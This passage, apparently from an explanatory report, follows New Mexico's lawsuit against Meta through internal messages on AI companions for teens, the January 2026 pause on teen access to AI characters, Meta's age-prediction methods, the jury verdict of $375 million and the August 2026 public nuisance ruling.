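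Reuters' opening sentence was more careful than its headline, reporting that Zuckerberg had approved giving minors access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The documents support this account of accepting a known risk better than they support the idea that he wanted the companions to have sexual conversations with minors. Other outlets went further. Gairola (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Allegedly Overruled Safety Staff On AI Chatbots For Teens*, described New Mexico's lawsuit as being about sexualized content that chatbot companions delivered to children, although it began as a case about social media. Gairola did note that the accounts of Zuckerberg's views came from summaries and colleagues' messages.

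Lawyers normally quote the documents that help their client, and the other side can present the rest. Meta had the complete email threads and the proposal that Zuckerberg reportedly found too restrictive. But in the replies these outlets published, Stone relied on the state's own extracts and cited no other document that would change their meaning. Confidentiality or legal caution might explain the omission a week before trial, so it is only weak evidence that no such document existed.

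How directly Zuckerberg was involved in the messages matters less to New Mexico's case than it did in news coverage. Biedscheid had dismissed him as a defendant in May 2024, which left Meta to answer for its own conduct. The rules of evidence generally allow one side to use statements that an opposing company's employees made about their own work, even if the chief executive never saw them. Sinha and Davis ran child safety policy and global safety, and Clegg ran global policy. Their concerns count as the company's knowledge whether or not Zuckerberg shared them.

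The extracts are all internal, so they cannot serve as the misleading public statement that a deception claim also needs. They are more directly useful for arguing that releasing the companions to teenagers was unconscionable.

The messages also cannot establish how often teenagers in New Mexico had sexual conversations with the chatbots, or what harm followed. The Journal's tests are better evidence of what the software would do, but the testers looked for failures and did not measure ordinary use. Meta's own conversation logs could have resolved the question for both sides.

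### What Meta asked the judge to keep from jurors

Before trial, each side may file motions in limine, requests that the judge keep certain evidence or subjects from the jury. Meta filed a long list, and chatbots were on it. Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health—and Zuckerberg’s Harvard Past* (2026) reported the requests on 21 January, two days before the pause. Meta also wanted to exclude references to:

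- self-harm and mental health;
- harms across the state as a whole;
- previous cases against Meta;
- the company's wealth;
- the app for rating people's looks that Zuckerberg made in college.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had previously defended Meta, told Wired that the requests about earlier cases, wealth and the college app seemed "pretty standard and straightforward". He considered others, including the one about chatbots, "quite aggressive", but cautioned that someone closer to the case might know of specific reasons for them.

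Some of those reasons are easy to guess. New Mexico's rules of evidence, like the federal ones, let a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Meta had argued since October that chatbots were outside the case. It could now add that jurors who read about romantic chatbots for teenagers might punish the company for those products instead of deciding whether it had misled people about Facebook and Instagram. Laura Marquez-Garrett, of the Social Media Victims Law Center, had told Axios she expected public awareness of generative AI to influence jurors in the California cases even without chatbot evidence. Meta had more reason to worry in Santa Fe, where the state had the emails.

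The argument for showing jurors the messages is that the two disputes are similar. New Mexico had accused Meta of playing down its employees' warnings about social media. In the messages, safety staff warned about a newer product and lost at least one argument over it, which could help jurors judge whether Meta was likely to have acted the same way before. The main weakness of this argument is that courts are wary of evidence that a defendant behaved badly on one occasion when its only purpose is to suggest that the defendant did so on another. The state would have had a stronger argument if it presented the chatbots as part of the apps whose safety Meta had advertised.

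It is unclear how New Mexico responded to Meta's request about chatbots, or how Biedscheid ruled on it. The state's filing of 26 January may have been part of its response. It came five days after Wired described the request, and its allegation that managers rejected guardrails their staff had recommended would have been a natural argument for keeping chatbots in the trial. However, Reuters did not identify the filing's purpose, so this connection is a guess.

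Biedscheid's later decisions give a partial picture. He held most of the evidence on statewide harm until Phase 2, which gave Meta much of what it had wanted on that subject during the jury phase. He heard expert testimony about chatbots in May, so he had not excluded them from the whole case.

On the day the chatbot messages became public, Biedscheid also denied Meta's request to bar live video and audio of the trial. The Albuquerque Journal's *Judge allows video streaming of Meta trial in Santa Fe* reported that Meta's lawyer Melanie Stambaugh argued that streaming would endanger testifying employees by revealing their names, faces and location in real time. She also said that broadcasting graphic evidence could hurt Meta's chance of a fair trial in other civil cases. Jury selection in the Los Angeles case was beginning that week.

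James Grayson, New Mexico's chief deputy attorney general, replied that Meta had not tried to exclude print reporters or still photographers, who could publish the same names and evidence. Biedscheid rejected Meta's request. He said that the courtroom was too small for everyone who might be interested and that the public's right to watch outweighed the risks, but that he would reconsider if anyone intimidated witnesses. Any internal document that lawyers showed to jurors in Santa Fe could now reach parents, legislators and opposing lawyers elsewhere the same day.

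## The January 2026 pause on teen access to AI characters

On 17 October 2025, two months after Reuters revealed Meta's chatbot guidelines, Meta previewed controls that would let parents supervise their teenagers' conversations with AI characters. In January 2026, before releasing any of these controls, Meta decided to pause all teen access to the characters.

### The controls Meta previewed in October 2025

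Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the plan in a blog post. Parents would be able to block particular AI characters or turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with them entirely, an option similar to one some Meta staff had wanted in 2024. Parents would also get "insights" into the topics their teenagers discussed with the characters and with the Meta AI assistant. Mosseri and Wang did not mention transcripts, so a parent might learn that a child had talked about relationships but not what the chatbot had replied.

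Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents would not be able to turn off the assistant, even though the 28 attorneys general who wrote to Meta that May had complained about the assistant.

The controls were due to start "early next year" on Instagram, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

Some protections were already in place. Meta said that teenagers could use only a limited group of characters, which focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies and avoided romance. Parents could cap total time on the app at as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta had also begun modeling its chatbots' answers to teenagers on movie ratings for ages 13 and up. (It added a note in April 2026, after an agreement with the film industry's ratings body, that the body had not endorsed this.)

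If those limits worked, teenagers who had told Meta their real age could already use only a restricted set of the characters available to adults, and the pause would take away that set.

### The announcement and its terms

Meta announced the pause on Friday 23 January 2026 by adding four paragraphs, marked 9:00 a.m. Pacific time, to its October blog post. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, wrote that the company had disclosed the move "quietly". That fairly describes the blog post, but Meta had also told the news site TechCrunch. Bloomberg had published a summary of TechCrunch's article by 9:14 a.m., so Meta had probably briefed TechCrunch in advance.

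The pause covered all of Meta's apps worldwide, far more than the first release of the parental controls would have covered. It was to start "in the coming weeks" and last until the new version was ready.

The pause applied to anyone who had given Meta a teenager's birthday, and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age prediction technology.

During the pause, teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant but not its AI characters, which remained available to adults. In effect, Meta took the strictest setting it had planned to offer parents and imposed it on every teenager it could identify. It made no exception for parents who were happy for their child to keep talking to a character about homework or football.

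Meta told TechCrunch that it still planned to offer AI characters to teenagers. The new characters would give age-appropriate answers, stick to topics such as education, sports and hobbies, and come with parental controls. According to Meta's October post, teenagers' characters already focused on almost the same topics, so the main addition Meta described was the parental controls. It may also have planned technical changes that it did not discuss.

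### How age prediction works

Meta can use the birthday on file to apply the pause to users who say they are teenagers, but it has to estimate the ages of users who say they are adults.

In a technical article, Meta (2022) described the software it used for this, an "adult classifier" that sorts people into teenagers (13 to 17) and adults (18 and over). Engineers train the model on signals such as when a person created their account and how they interact with other profiles and content. People of similar ages tend to respond to certain content in similar ways, and the model learns those patterns.

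Meta checks the model's accuracy by comparing its answers with labels from reviewers. After Meta removes identifying details, the reviewers read posts that are strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, and label each person who posted as a teenager or an adult. Meta does this for each new country before using the model there, and reruns the model regularly to take in new information.

Teenagers who want to pass as adults have a reason not to post about turning 15, so a test built on such posts may include too few of the teenagers it is most important to detect. Meta said it had a framework to keep the test data representative, but it did not explain how the framework accounted for teenagers who deliberately hide their age.

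*Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a more recent list of the clues about users' ages that Meta uses on Instagram. They include posts about school or birthdays, the posts a person likes, comments on or lingers over, who their friends are, and when they log in. Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably of school age. No single clue is reliable, since plenty of adults work during school hours, but several together can contradict a stated birthday.

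For years Meta mainly used such estimates to keep teenagers out of adult features like Facebook Dating and to apply safeguards. In April 2025 it started a broader test in the United States, according to Instagram's *Working with Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025). The software would look for accounts with an adult birthday that seemed to belong to teenagers, and move them into Instagram's Teen Accounts, which by default limit who can contact teenagers and what they see. Meta extended the test to the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia that September.

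### Four users and two kinds of error

Under the pause, a hypothetical 15-year-old Instagram user who gave her real birthday would lose access to the AI characters without Meta having to predict her age.

Her classmate, also 15, registered as a 21-year-old. Most of his friends are in his school year, he comments on the school's basketball games, and several people have wished him a happy fifteenth birthday. He rarely opens the app between eight and three. The model would probably flag him as a teenager, and he would lose access to the AI characters too.

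The third user is 16. She opened an account last week with an adult birthday and has done little on it except talk to AI characters. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that it had to check how the classifier performed for new users, because they had not yet interacted with much content. Her account offers little evidence against her stated age, so she would probably keep her access.

The last is a 23-year-old who coaches a high school team. He follows his players, posts about school events and stays off his phone during the day. The software could mistake him for a student and block him even though he gave his real age.

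The two errors have very different consequences. The coach loses access to a chatbot until Meta corrects the mistake. Instagram said in 2025 that people wrongly placed in teen settings could change those settings, and Meta also accepts identity documents as proof of age. The 16-year-old is worse off because Meta treats her as an adult in every respect. The pause doesn't apply to her, and she can use the full range of characters without even the topic limits that applied to teenagers before the pause.

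A company can usually miss fewer teenagers by flagging people on weaker evidence, but it will then mistake more adults for teenagers. For AI characters alone, there is a good case for flagging people on fairly weak evidence. If the same flag changes the whole account, however, mistaking adults for teenagers becomes more dangerous. For example, Meta stops adults from messaging teenagers who do not follow them, and an adult mistaken for a teenager might get around that rule. Meta did not say in January how sure it had to be before blocking someone from the characters.

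It is also unclear how often the software made either mistake. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reported in May, when Meta announced further age checks, that the company had disclosed no error rates and nothing about accuracy near the age of 18. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court recorded that Meta's internal data showed 1,030,640 monthly adult Instagram users in the state in March 2024. If the software wrongly flagged even one percent of them, about 10,300 adults would lose the characters in New Mexico alone.

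Fortune (2026) reported in its coverage of Meta's August 2026 settlement with other states that the company's software for catching children who lied about their age "did not always work". In the settlement, Meta agreed to specific targets for how often it mistakes minors for adults, and to regular outside audits.

### Where Meta was using age prediction

Meta announced a worldwide pause, but it was not yet using its technology for finding suspected teenagers and moving them into Teen Accounts worldwide. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), published in May, listed only the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as places where the technology had launched, and only on Instagram. Meta was then extending it to Instagram in the European Union and Brazil, and to Facebook in the United States "for the first time".

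Meta expanded Instagram's AI age estimation worldwide on 9 November 2026, more than nine months after it announced the pause. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) reported that the company expected to bring millions more teenagers under the Teen Account settings. Holt's *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026) added that Meta would also use the technology more on Facebook and Threads.

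These dates suggest, but do not prove, that the pause may at first have missed many teenagers who had given an adult birthday, especially outside those four countries. Meta had used its older classifier for other purposes and could have used it to block suspected teenagers from the characters in places where it was not yet changing their other settings. Meta did not say whether it did this.

Issa Bee, New Mexico's decoy 13-year-old, had an adult birth date, so the pause would have reached an account like hers only through age prediction. Her age would have been hard to predict. Her photos suggested she was a child, but most of her followers were adult men, and a model that considers a person's connections might treat that as evidence that she was an adult. Her account was also on Facebook, where Meta did not start moving suspected American teenagers into Teen Accounts until May 2026.

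Meta requires anyone who tries to change their age from under 18 to over 18 to show identification or let the company Yoti estimate their age from their face. It would be easier for a teenager who wanted the characters back to try opening a new account with a false birthday, which would leave Meta relying on age prediction again.

### Meta's stated reason

Meta said in its update that it had started building a new version of the characters "to give people an even better experience" and was pausing teenagers' access while it worked on it. Spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the new version was for both adults and teenagers, and that "rather than building the parental controls twice" Meta would add them only to that version. Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* reprinted her explanation. Meta also told TechCrunch that parents had asked for more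 insight into their teenagers' conversations with characters and more control over them.

Vogel's explanation is a sensible reason not to finish the controls for the old characters, but it does not explain why teenagers had to stop using those characters in the meantime. Teenagers had already been using them without the new controls, and adults could keep using them.

The remark about parents helps explain why Meta closed access. Meta had promised the controls for early 2026 and had now decided not to build them for the existing characters. If it had left those characters open, teenagers would have kept using them past the promised date while their parents waited for a product with no release date. This is a plausible reading of the two statements together, though Meta did not make this argument itself.

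The pause also made it less obvious that the parental controls were late. Engadget corrected its report the same day to say that the controls had not yet rolled out. Parents would soon have no characters to block, but the promised insights into conversations with the assistant were still relevant because teenagers could still use it. Vogel said those insights were "coming soon".

Meta gave no end date for the pause or timetable for the new characters, and it did not say how many teenagers used the existing ones. Instagram had put at least 54 million teenagers into Teen Accounts by April 2025, but that figure covers everyone in the program, whether or not they had used a chatbot.

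The update also did not mention the New Mexico lawsuit, the Los Angeles trial, the 2025 reports of sexual conversations, or the investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general. Meta did not suggest that the existing characters were unsafe for teenagers. A company about to face a jury has an obvious reason to avoid saying so, so the omission is weak evidence about its motives. Reporters noted how close the trials were, and the timing soon led to other explanations for the pause.

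### When the block took effect

The exact date the block began is unclear. Meta said only that it would start in "the coming weeks". When Meta next updated the post, on 16 April 2026, it discussed the movie ratings and did not mention whether the block had begun.

The jury trial in Santa Fe opened ten days after the announcement, so teenagers may still have been able to use the characters when it started. Headlines that said Meta "halts" teen access were describing the company's decision, and teenagers may not have noticed any change in their apps that day.

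## The jury trial of February and March 2026

Phase 1 began with jury selection on 2 February 2026, and both sides gave opening statements a week later. The jury had to decide whether Meta had deceived people in New Mexico about the safety of its apps or had taken unconscionable advantage of them.

Donald Migliori, a lawyer for the state, told jurors on 9 February that Meta had misrepresented its platforms to the public while it "clearly knew that youth safety is not its corporate priority". Huff replied for Meta that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*).

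Meta did not deny that children came across dangerous material on its apps. The dispute was over how much the company had known about the dangers and how much of that it had told the public, so the state relied heavily on former employees and internal documents.

### Arturo Bejar's testimony

Arturo Bejar testified on 10 February. He had run Meta's "Protect and Care" engineering team from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. According to ABC 17 News, he described how he tried to warn Meta's executives after his 14-year-old daughter received sexual solicitations on Instagram.

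A former Facebook safety executive, evidently Bejar, also testified that day that safety proposals met growing resistance inside the company and that colleagues from outside the safety teams "whittled down" their effectiveness (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Gave Short Shrift To Safety Efforts, Ex-Exec Testifies*).

Bejar testified that Meta's product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including people whose interest was "little girls". His criticism was that Meta's recommendation software worked as designed for users it should never have helped, rather than that its filters missed some bad posts.

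Bejar had also tested Meta's safety features for teenagers, and the state played recordings of what he saw. *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials* (Swift and Hughes, 2026) described lewd videos, many showing scantily clad minors. Meta tried to exclude the recordings. Its lawyers then asked Bejar why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos.

The question had some merit because Meta's software learns from how people behave, so a tester who lingers on sexual videos may receive more of them than an ordinary teenager would. But curious teenagers also linger on such videos, as do adults with a sexual interest in children. The recordings are therefore weak evidence of what a typical user sees, but better evidence of how the software responds to someone who shows an interest in sexual videos.

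The judge in the Los Angeles trial excluded evidence about content, so jurors there could not have watched such recordings. Biedscheid was more lenient, which suits a deception claim because it is hard for jurors to judge whether a statement about safety is true without seeing some of what is on the app.

Jurors had asked about direct messages and other basic features, so Biedscheid allowed David Ackerman, one of the state's lawyers, to record his own Instagram feed as a demonstration. The recording included a video in which someone said she "was grooming a 15-year-old". Biedscheid called the attempt to use it "obviously dumb", and Ackerman apologized and had the clip cut. Jurors eventually saw mostly dogs and sports, starting with a fan page for the New Jersey Devils hockey team.

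### Recommendations and addictive design

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified on 12 and 13 February as an expert on the systems that social media companies use to prevent abuse. He said people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" and as "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users. An internal report had used the term "addictive-like" as early as 2018.

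The most damaging figures about recommendations came from a test Meta ran in June 2019. Staff studying inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram found that 26 percent of the people it recommended to "Groomers" were teenagers. They also found that Instagram would show anyone who followed minors' accounts more accounts like them, as well as photos of teenagers in the Explore tab. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quoted a document about the test in its August ruling, which drew on both phases. The court did not record when the state introduced the document.

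The 26 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often Instagram recommended teenagers' accounts to users in general. If teenagers made up about a quarter of all recommended accounts, the software was not steering groomers toward them in particular. But it was still recommending teenagers' accounts to groomers, and Meta knew this after June 2019.

In an October 2020 chat, a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of "violating adult/minor connections". The ruling does not explain how the employee arrived at the number.

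Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified on 17 February that Meta could have designed its recommendations differently. Developers choose an algorithm's goal. Meta's algorithm predicted what users would engage with, but Narayanan said the company could have given more weight to safety, asked people more often what they valued, or measured the value of its apps over longer periods than its usual short experiments. His testimony supported the state's argument that recommendations were Meta's own conduct, regardless of who posted the content.

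### The estimate of abuse

Jennifer O'Brien, the state's expert on child sexual abuse, testified on 19 February that an estimated 70,784 children in New Mexico had experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023. She said 11.5 million minors in the United States, about one in six people under 18, had experienced such abuse (Swift and Yuan, 2026, *Jury hears from disillusioned Meta researcher at New Mexico trial*).

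These numbers show the scale of the problem but not Meta's share of it, because the category includes cases involving any technology, not just Facebook or Instagram. Other witnesses linked the problem to Instagram, though with much smaller numbers. Benjamin Zwiebel, a special agent with the New Mexico Department of Justice, said his unit received dozens of reports a month about the sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram. In sextortion, an offender threatens to expose a child's nude images, typically to get money. Eric Crites, who runs an arts school in Santa Fe, told jurors that this had happened to his son on Instagram at 15.

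Katherine de la Rosa Salazar, an assistant principal at an Albuquerque middle school, described several students who had been sexually exploited, including a girl who stayed in the bathroom instead of going to class. Meta tried to show that Salazar reported too much. Its lawyer, Alex Parkinson, wanted to show jurors an image she had reported that, in his view, did not break Meta's rules. Salazar did not remember the image, so it was never entered into evidence.

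### The executives' recorded testimony

Jurors saw Meta's current executives only on video during the state's case (Hughes, 2026, *Social media executives' live testimony not guaranteed in US trials*). The state played its deposition of Mosseri on 3 March and its deposition of Zuckerberg the next day.

Previn Warren, a lawyer for the state, confronted Zuckerberg with messages going back to 2008 in which users and employees discussed addictive or "problematic" use. Zuckerberg objected to the word "addictive", which he said people sometimes use colloquially, but accepted that problematic use was a well-known issue (Salvatore, 2026, *Zuckerberg Denies 'Addiction' In Testimony Played To NM Jury*).

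Zuckerberg also conceded that he had once set employees goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on the platform, but said Meta had used other measures since 2017. The concession helped the state's case on motive, though by his account the policy had ended more than eight years before the trial.

Lawyers then asked about cosmetic filters, which alter a person's face in photos and videos. Zuckerberg had lifted Instagram's temporary ban on filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" (Newsday, 2026) and had not found the examples of harm convincing. His reasoning is similar to the "non-censorship" position on chatbots that a February 2024 meeting summary attributed to him.

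### Meta's defense

Meta began calling its own witnesses on 5 March. It argued that it had told the public about the risks while working hard to reduce them. Its best evidence of disclosure was a long record of public warnings, including the regular reports with the "prevalence" figures that the state's complaint had attacked. Mosseri told jurors that the company also disclosed risks in blog posts and service agreements. "We believe it’s important to disclose the risks," he said, "but to do so in a consistent and rigorous way."

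This evidence was directly relevant to the deception claim, because it is harder to prove that a company lied about bad material getting through when it has repeatedly said so publicly.

The warnings were too general. A parent could learn from them that some harmful content slips past the filters, but not that Instagram itself recommended teenagers to groomers, which Meta's staff had written down in 2019. Biedscheid later found the published reports inadequate and hard to reach, though he based this partly on demonstrations in May that the jurors never saw.

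Meta's evidence about its safety work was more mixed:

- A safety specialist called Meta's detection of child sexual abuse material the best in its class, but conceded that nobody can know how much gets through (Salvatore (2026), in *Meta's Child Sex Abuse Shield Is Top Tier, Safety Expert Says*).
- Another expert acknowledged the shortcomings that internal audits had found, and argued that the audits themselves proved that Meta took safety seriously (Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Witness Says Spotty Audits Show Commitment To Safety*).
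- Meta's head of child safety policy said that investigators who marked a request for records as an emergency got a response in 67 minutes on average (Salvatore (2026), in *Meta Offers Special Portal For Crime Investigators, Jury Told*).

The response time is impressive, but it concerns what Meta does once police suspect a crime. The argument about audits is only partly convincing, because audits show that a company is looking for problems, while Bejar's complaint was about what Meta did after its safety staff had found them.

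A psychology expert told jurors that the state was treating normal behavior as addiction, according to *Meta Expert Says NM's Case Is About Normal Behavior* (Salvatore, 2026). How much use counts as a problem depends on the definition. An August 2022 Meta presentation found behavior associated with problematic use in 18.3 percent of Instagram's weekly teenage users. A report on the closing arguments, *One in three teens 'experienced problematic use' of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026), gave a figure nearly twice as high in its headline.

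Some testimony from the state's own witnesses also helped Meta. Kimothi Cain, a child psychiatrist, blamed social media for worsening the conditions she treats but agreed that it helps people connect with friends and family.

### What the jury decided

Meta finished presenting evidence on Friday 20 March. The same day, Biedscheid removed one of the three UPA counts from the draft jury instructions, according to Newsday. That left one claim of unfair or deceptive practices and one of unconscionable practices.

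In her closing argument for the state on 23 March, Linda Singer told jurors that Meta had failed "over and over again to act honestly and transparently" for a decade. Huff again pointed to the disclosures and said they meant that Meta "did not knowingly and intentionally lie to the public".

The jury deliberated for less than a day. On 24 March it found for the state on both claims, as Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in New Mexico trial* reported:

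| Claim | What the jury found |
|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practices | Meta knowingly engaged in an unfair or deceptive trade practice |
| Unconscionable practices | Meta knowingly took advantage of New Mexico residents' lack of knowledge |

Jurors also found that Meta had acted willfully, according to Prokop (2026). That finding mattered because the civil penalties depended on it.

On the deception claim, jurors considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis, and a checklist of things the state said Meta had known and failed to disclose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* listed some of them: problems enforcing the ban on users under 13, the prevalence of content about teen suicide, and the way algorithms favored sensational or harmful material. The checklist answered Huff's defense, since a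 company can publish many true warnings and still omit the most important facts.

The Associated Press reported that the jury determined that Meta "knowingly harmed children’s mental health". This goes further than the jury's two findings, which were that Meta had misled people and had exploited their lack of knowledge. Jurors did not have to decide how much illness the apps had caused, a question that took up much of the second phase.

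Meta said it respectfully disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

### How the penalty came to $375 million

Penalties were capped at $5,000 per violation, so the total depended mostly on how violations were counted. The state wanted to count them by the number of teenagers. Meta wanted one penalty for each misleading statement or unfair practice, so even a hundred violations would have cost it no more than $500,000.

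Instruction 16 required jurors to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. This was close to the state's approach, but narrower than counting every teenage user, since it excluded teenagers who would have joined Instagram anyway.

The jury found 75,000 violations and set the penalty for each at the maximum of $5,000, for a total of $375 million. Two days later, the court issued an order correcting the verdict form. Biedscheid's August ruling cites that order for the same figures Reuters reported on the day of the verdict.

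Singer had asked for far more. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) reported both of her calculations:

| Proposal or result | What it counted | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's main request | 208,700 teenage users of Instagram and Facebook | $5,000 under each of two claims | About $2.09 billion |
| State's alternative | Based on an estimate that 21 percent of teenage users experienced harm | Not explained | $1.3 billion |
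| Verdict | 75,000 violations | $5,000 each | $375 million |

The alternative amount cannot be calculated from the figures reported with it alone. Twenty-one percent of 208,700 teenagers, at $10,000 each, comes to about $438 million, so the state must have also multiplied by another number.

Huff called the main request "a shocking number" and said it would be several times the largest judgment in New Mexico's history. He complained that Meta's lawyers had learned only that weekend that the state would ask for a sum, and had first seen the calculation during Singer's closing argument. The state had also not called an expert to explain it. These objections to a $2 billion request were reasonable, but they are weaker against the verdict, which was about 18 percent of that amount and was based on the jury's own count.

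Zachary Ward testified that Instagram had an average of 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024. The number of violations equals about 42 percent of that average, but this percentage does not show what share of the state's teenage users Meta deceived. Many more than 180,116 people used Instagram at those ages over the seven years, as some users turned 18 and other children turned 13. The average also leaves out Facebook and children under 13. It is also unclear whether jurors counted anyone twice, once under each claim, as the state had proposed.

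Juror Linda Payton told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected and then chosen the maximum penalty, because she thought each child was worth the maximum amount. She did not say which numbers the jurors had compromised between.

The penalty was only about 0.025 percent of Meta's value, which the Associated Press put at $1.5 trillion. Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading. The verdict did not require Meta to change its apps.

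### What jurors heard about chatbots and the pause

Jurors probably heard about Meta's chatbots from McCoy, although no public account proves it. In *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, NYU Tandon, his university's engineering school, said that he had served as an expert witness in the New Mexico case and had cited Meta's internal tests. In those tests, the company's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67 percent of the time.

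The school did not say whether McCoy cited the tests in court or in a written report, but the dates suggest that he did so in court. He testified on Thursday 12 and Friday 13 February. On Monday 16 February, Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), which seems to be about the same tests. The state also had at least one witness on the stand that morning, according to the session list in Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), which covers only proceedings before the jury.

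If McCoy did tell jurors about the tests, Biedscheid had not fully granted Meta's pretrial request to keep chatbots out of the trial. The state's purpose is not on record, but it would most naturally use such evidence to show that Meta knew from its own work that its protections for children could fail, which was also the point of the 2019 test on groomers.

The chatbot tests are problematic as evidence against Meta because the product was unreleased. Companies test products to find faults before the public does, and Meta could say it had done so. The words "up to" also mean that 67 percent was the worst result, not the average.

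It is unclear whether jurors saw the 2024 messages about romantic chatbots. Davis, who had warned in those messages about adults creating underage companions, testified for Meta on 16 March. *Meta's Antigone Davis draws on personal experience in New Mexico trial testimony* (Hughes, 2026) describes her as giving a personal view of how the company helps its users. Meta's head of child safety policy testified three days later. Ravi Sinha held that job when he objected to the same idea as Davis. Either witness would have been a natural person to ask about the messages. Newsday's account of Zuckerberg's deposition covers addiction, time spent and cosmetic filters, but not chatbots.

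Biedscheid's August ruling does not settle the matter. He cited only testimony from May for his finding that people used Meta's chatbots in sexualized ways. He also criticized Meta for seeming surprised that teenagers misused the chatbots, but did not say in which phase Meta had expressed this surprise.

The reported items on the jurors' checklist do not include chatbots, and Instruction 16 referred to the risks of using "the platform". There is no sign that chatbots accounted for any of the 75,000 violations.

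No record shows that jurors heard about the pause. Zuckerberg could not have discussed it in his deposition, which lawyers recorded in 2025. Mosseri could have discussed it when he testified again on 10 March, since he had co-written the blog post that Meta updated to announce the pause. It is unclear whether anyone asked him about it.

Both sides had reasons not to bring up the pause. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a defendant's later safety measures to prove it was at fault earlier, though they may allow such evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. Meta could have presented the pause as proof that it was careful with teenagers, but the state could then have asked why Meta had let them use the characters until 2026.

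## The public nuisance ruling of August 2026

Phase 2 opened on 4 May 2026, six weeks after the verdict. On 6 August Biedscheid ruled in a 68-page decision that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for users in New Mexico, but refused many of the changes the state had requested. Chatbots appear in one of his findings and in three paragraphs of the order.

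### What the state wanted

The state asked for $3.7 billion on the first day, Salvatore (2026) reported in *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*. The money would pay for programs run by mental health providers, police and educators, according to TechYes' *Meta new mexico public nuisance injunctive relief*. The state also wanted age verification, an end to late-night and school-day notifications for teenagers, and a 99 percent detection rate for new child sexual abuse material. Its later written proposals included an independent child safety monitor and a ban on end-to-end encryption, which keeps Meta from reading users' messages.

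By June the state had reduced its request to $953 million, Koch (2026) reported in *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*. It is unclear why.

AI Law Wiki's *News New Mexico v Meta Shutdown Threat 2026* (2026) described a brief in which Meta said sweeping new safety features could force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico. Meta's lawyers repeated the warning at the opening of Phase 2 and called the state's requests infeasible.

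Meta's objection to the 99 percent target had merit, because a company can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how much material it missed, and Meta's own safety specialist had told the jury that nobody can know that. The threat to leave is harder to assess. Building special versions of the apps for such a small market might cost more than it is worth, but a company trying to avoid an expensive order also has an incentive to say so.

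Biedscheid did not discuss the threat in his decision, but he accepted the principle behind it, writing that he had to abate the nuisance without making Meta's platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible".

### The polluting factory

Meta introduced the comparison between its apps and a factory. Its lawyers argued that if a factory's smoke harms a town, a court may order the owner to stop the smoke and cure the existing harm, but may not demolish the factory, obstruct its production, or make the owner treat unrelated illnesses far into the future.

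Biedscheid agreed and applied the analogy to Meta, with the apps as the factory, the posts and advertising as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. He conceded in a footnote that the comparison might not age well.

The analogy helped him with the hardest part of the nuisance claim. Meta argued that its services are private and that many injured users do not add up to an injured public. Biedscheid answered that the harm spreads beyond the apps, as smoke does beyond a factory, and burdens schools, hospitals and the police. He drew on testimony from people who work in them:

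- Gregory Frostad, an assistant secretary of education, said every school superintendent in the state had reported problems with social media, and that when they raised concerns it was typically about Instagram.
- Kimothi Cain, the child psychiatrist who had also testified to the jury, said children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed.
- Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, said investigators needed a warrant to open about 75 percent of Meta's abuse reports because nobody at Meta had reviewed them first. He called most of the company's reports "junk tips".

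Talley's evidence fits the analogy best because it concerns a burden that Meta's own practice places directly on a public agency. The argument about hospitals is easier to attack. Alcohol and fast food also put people in the hospital, and if that were enough, a wide range of legal products could be public nuisances. Biedscheid also found that Meta's conduct was "injurious to public health, safety, morals or welfare", which New Mexico's nuisance statute, Section 30-8-1, covers separately.

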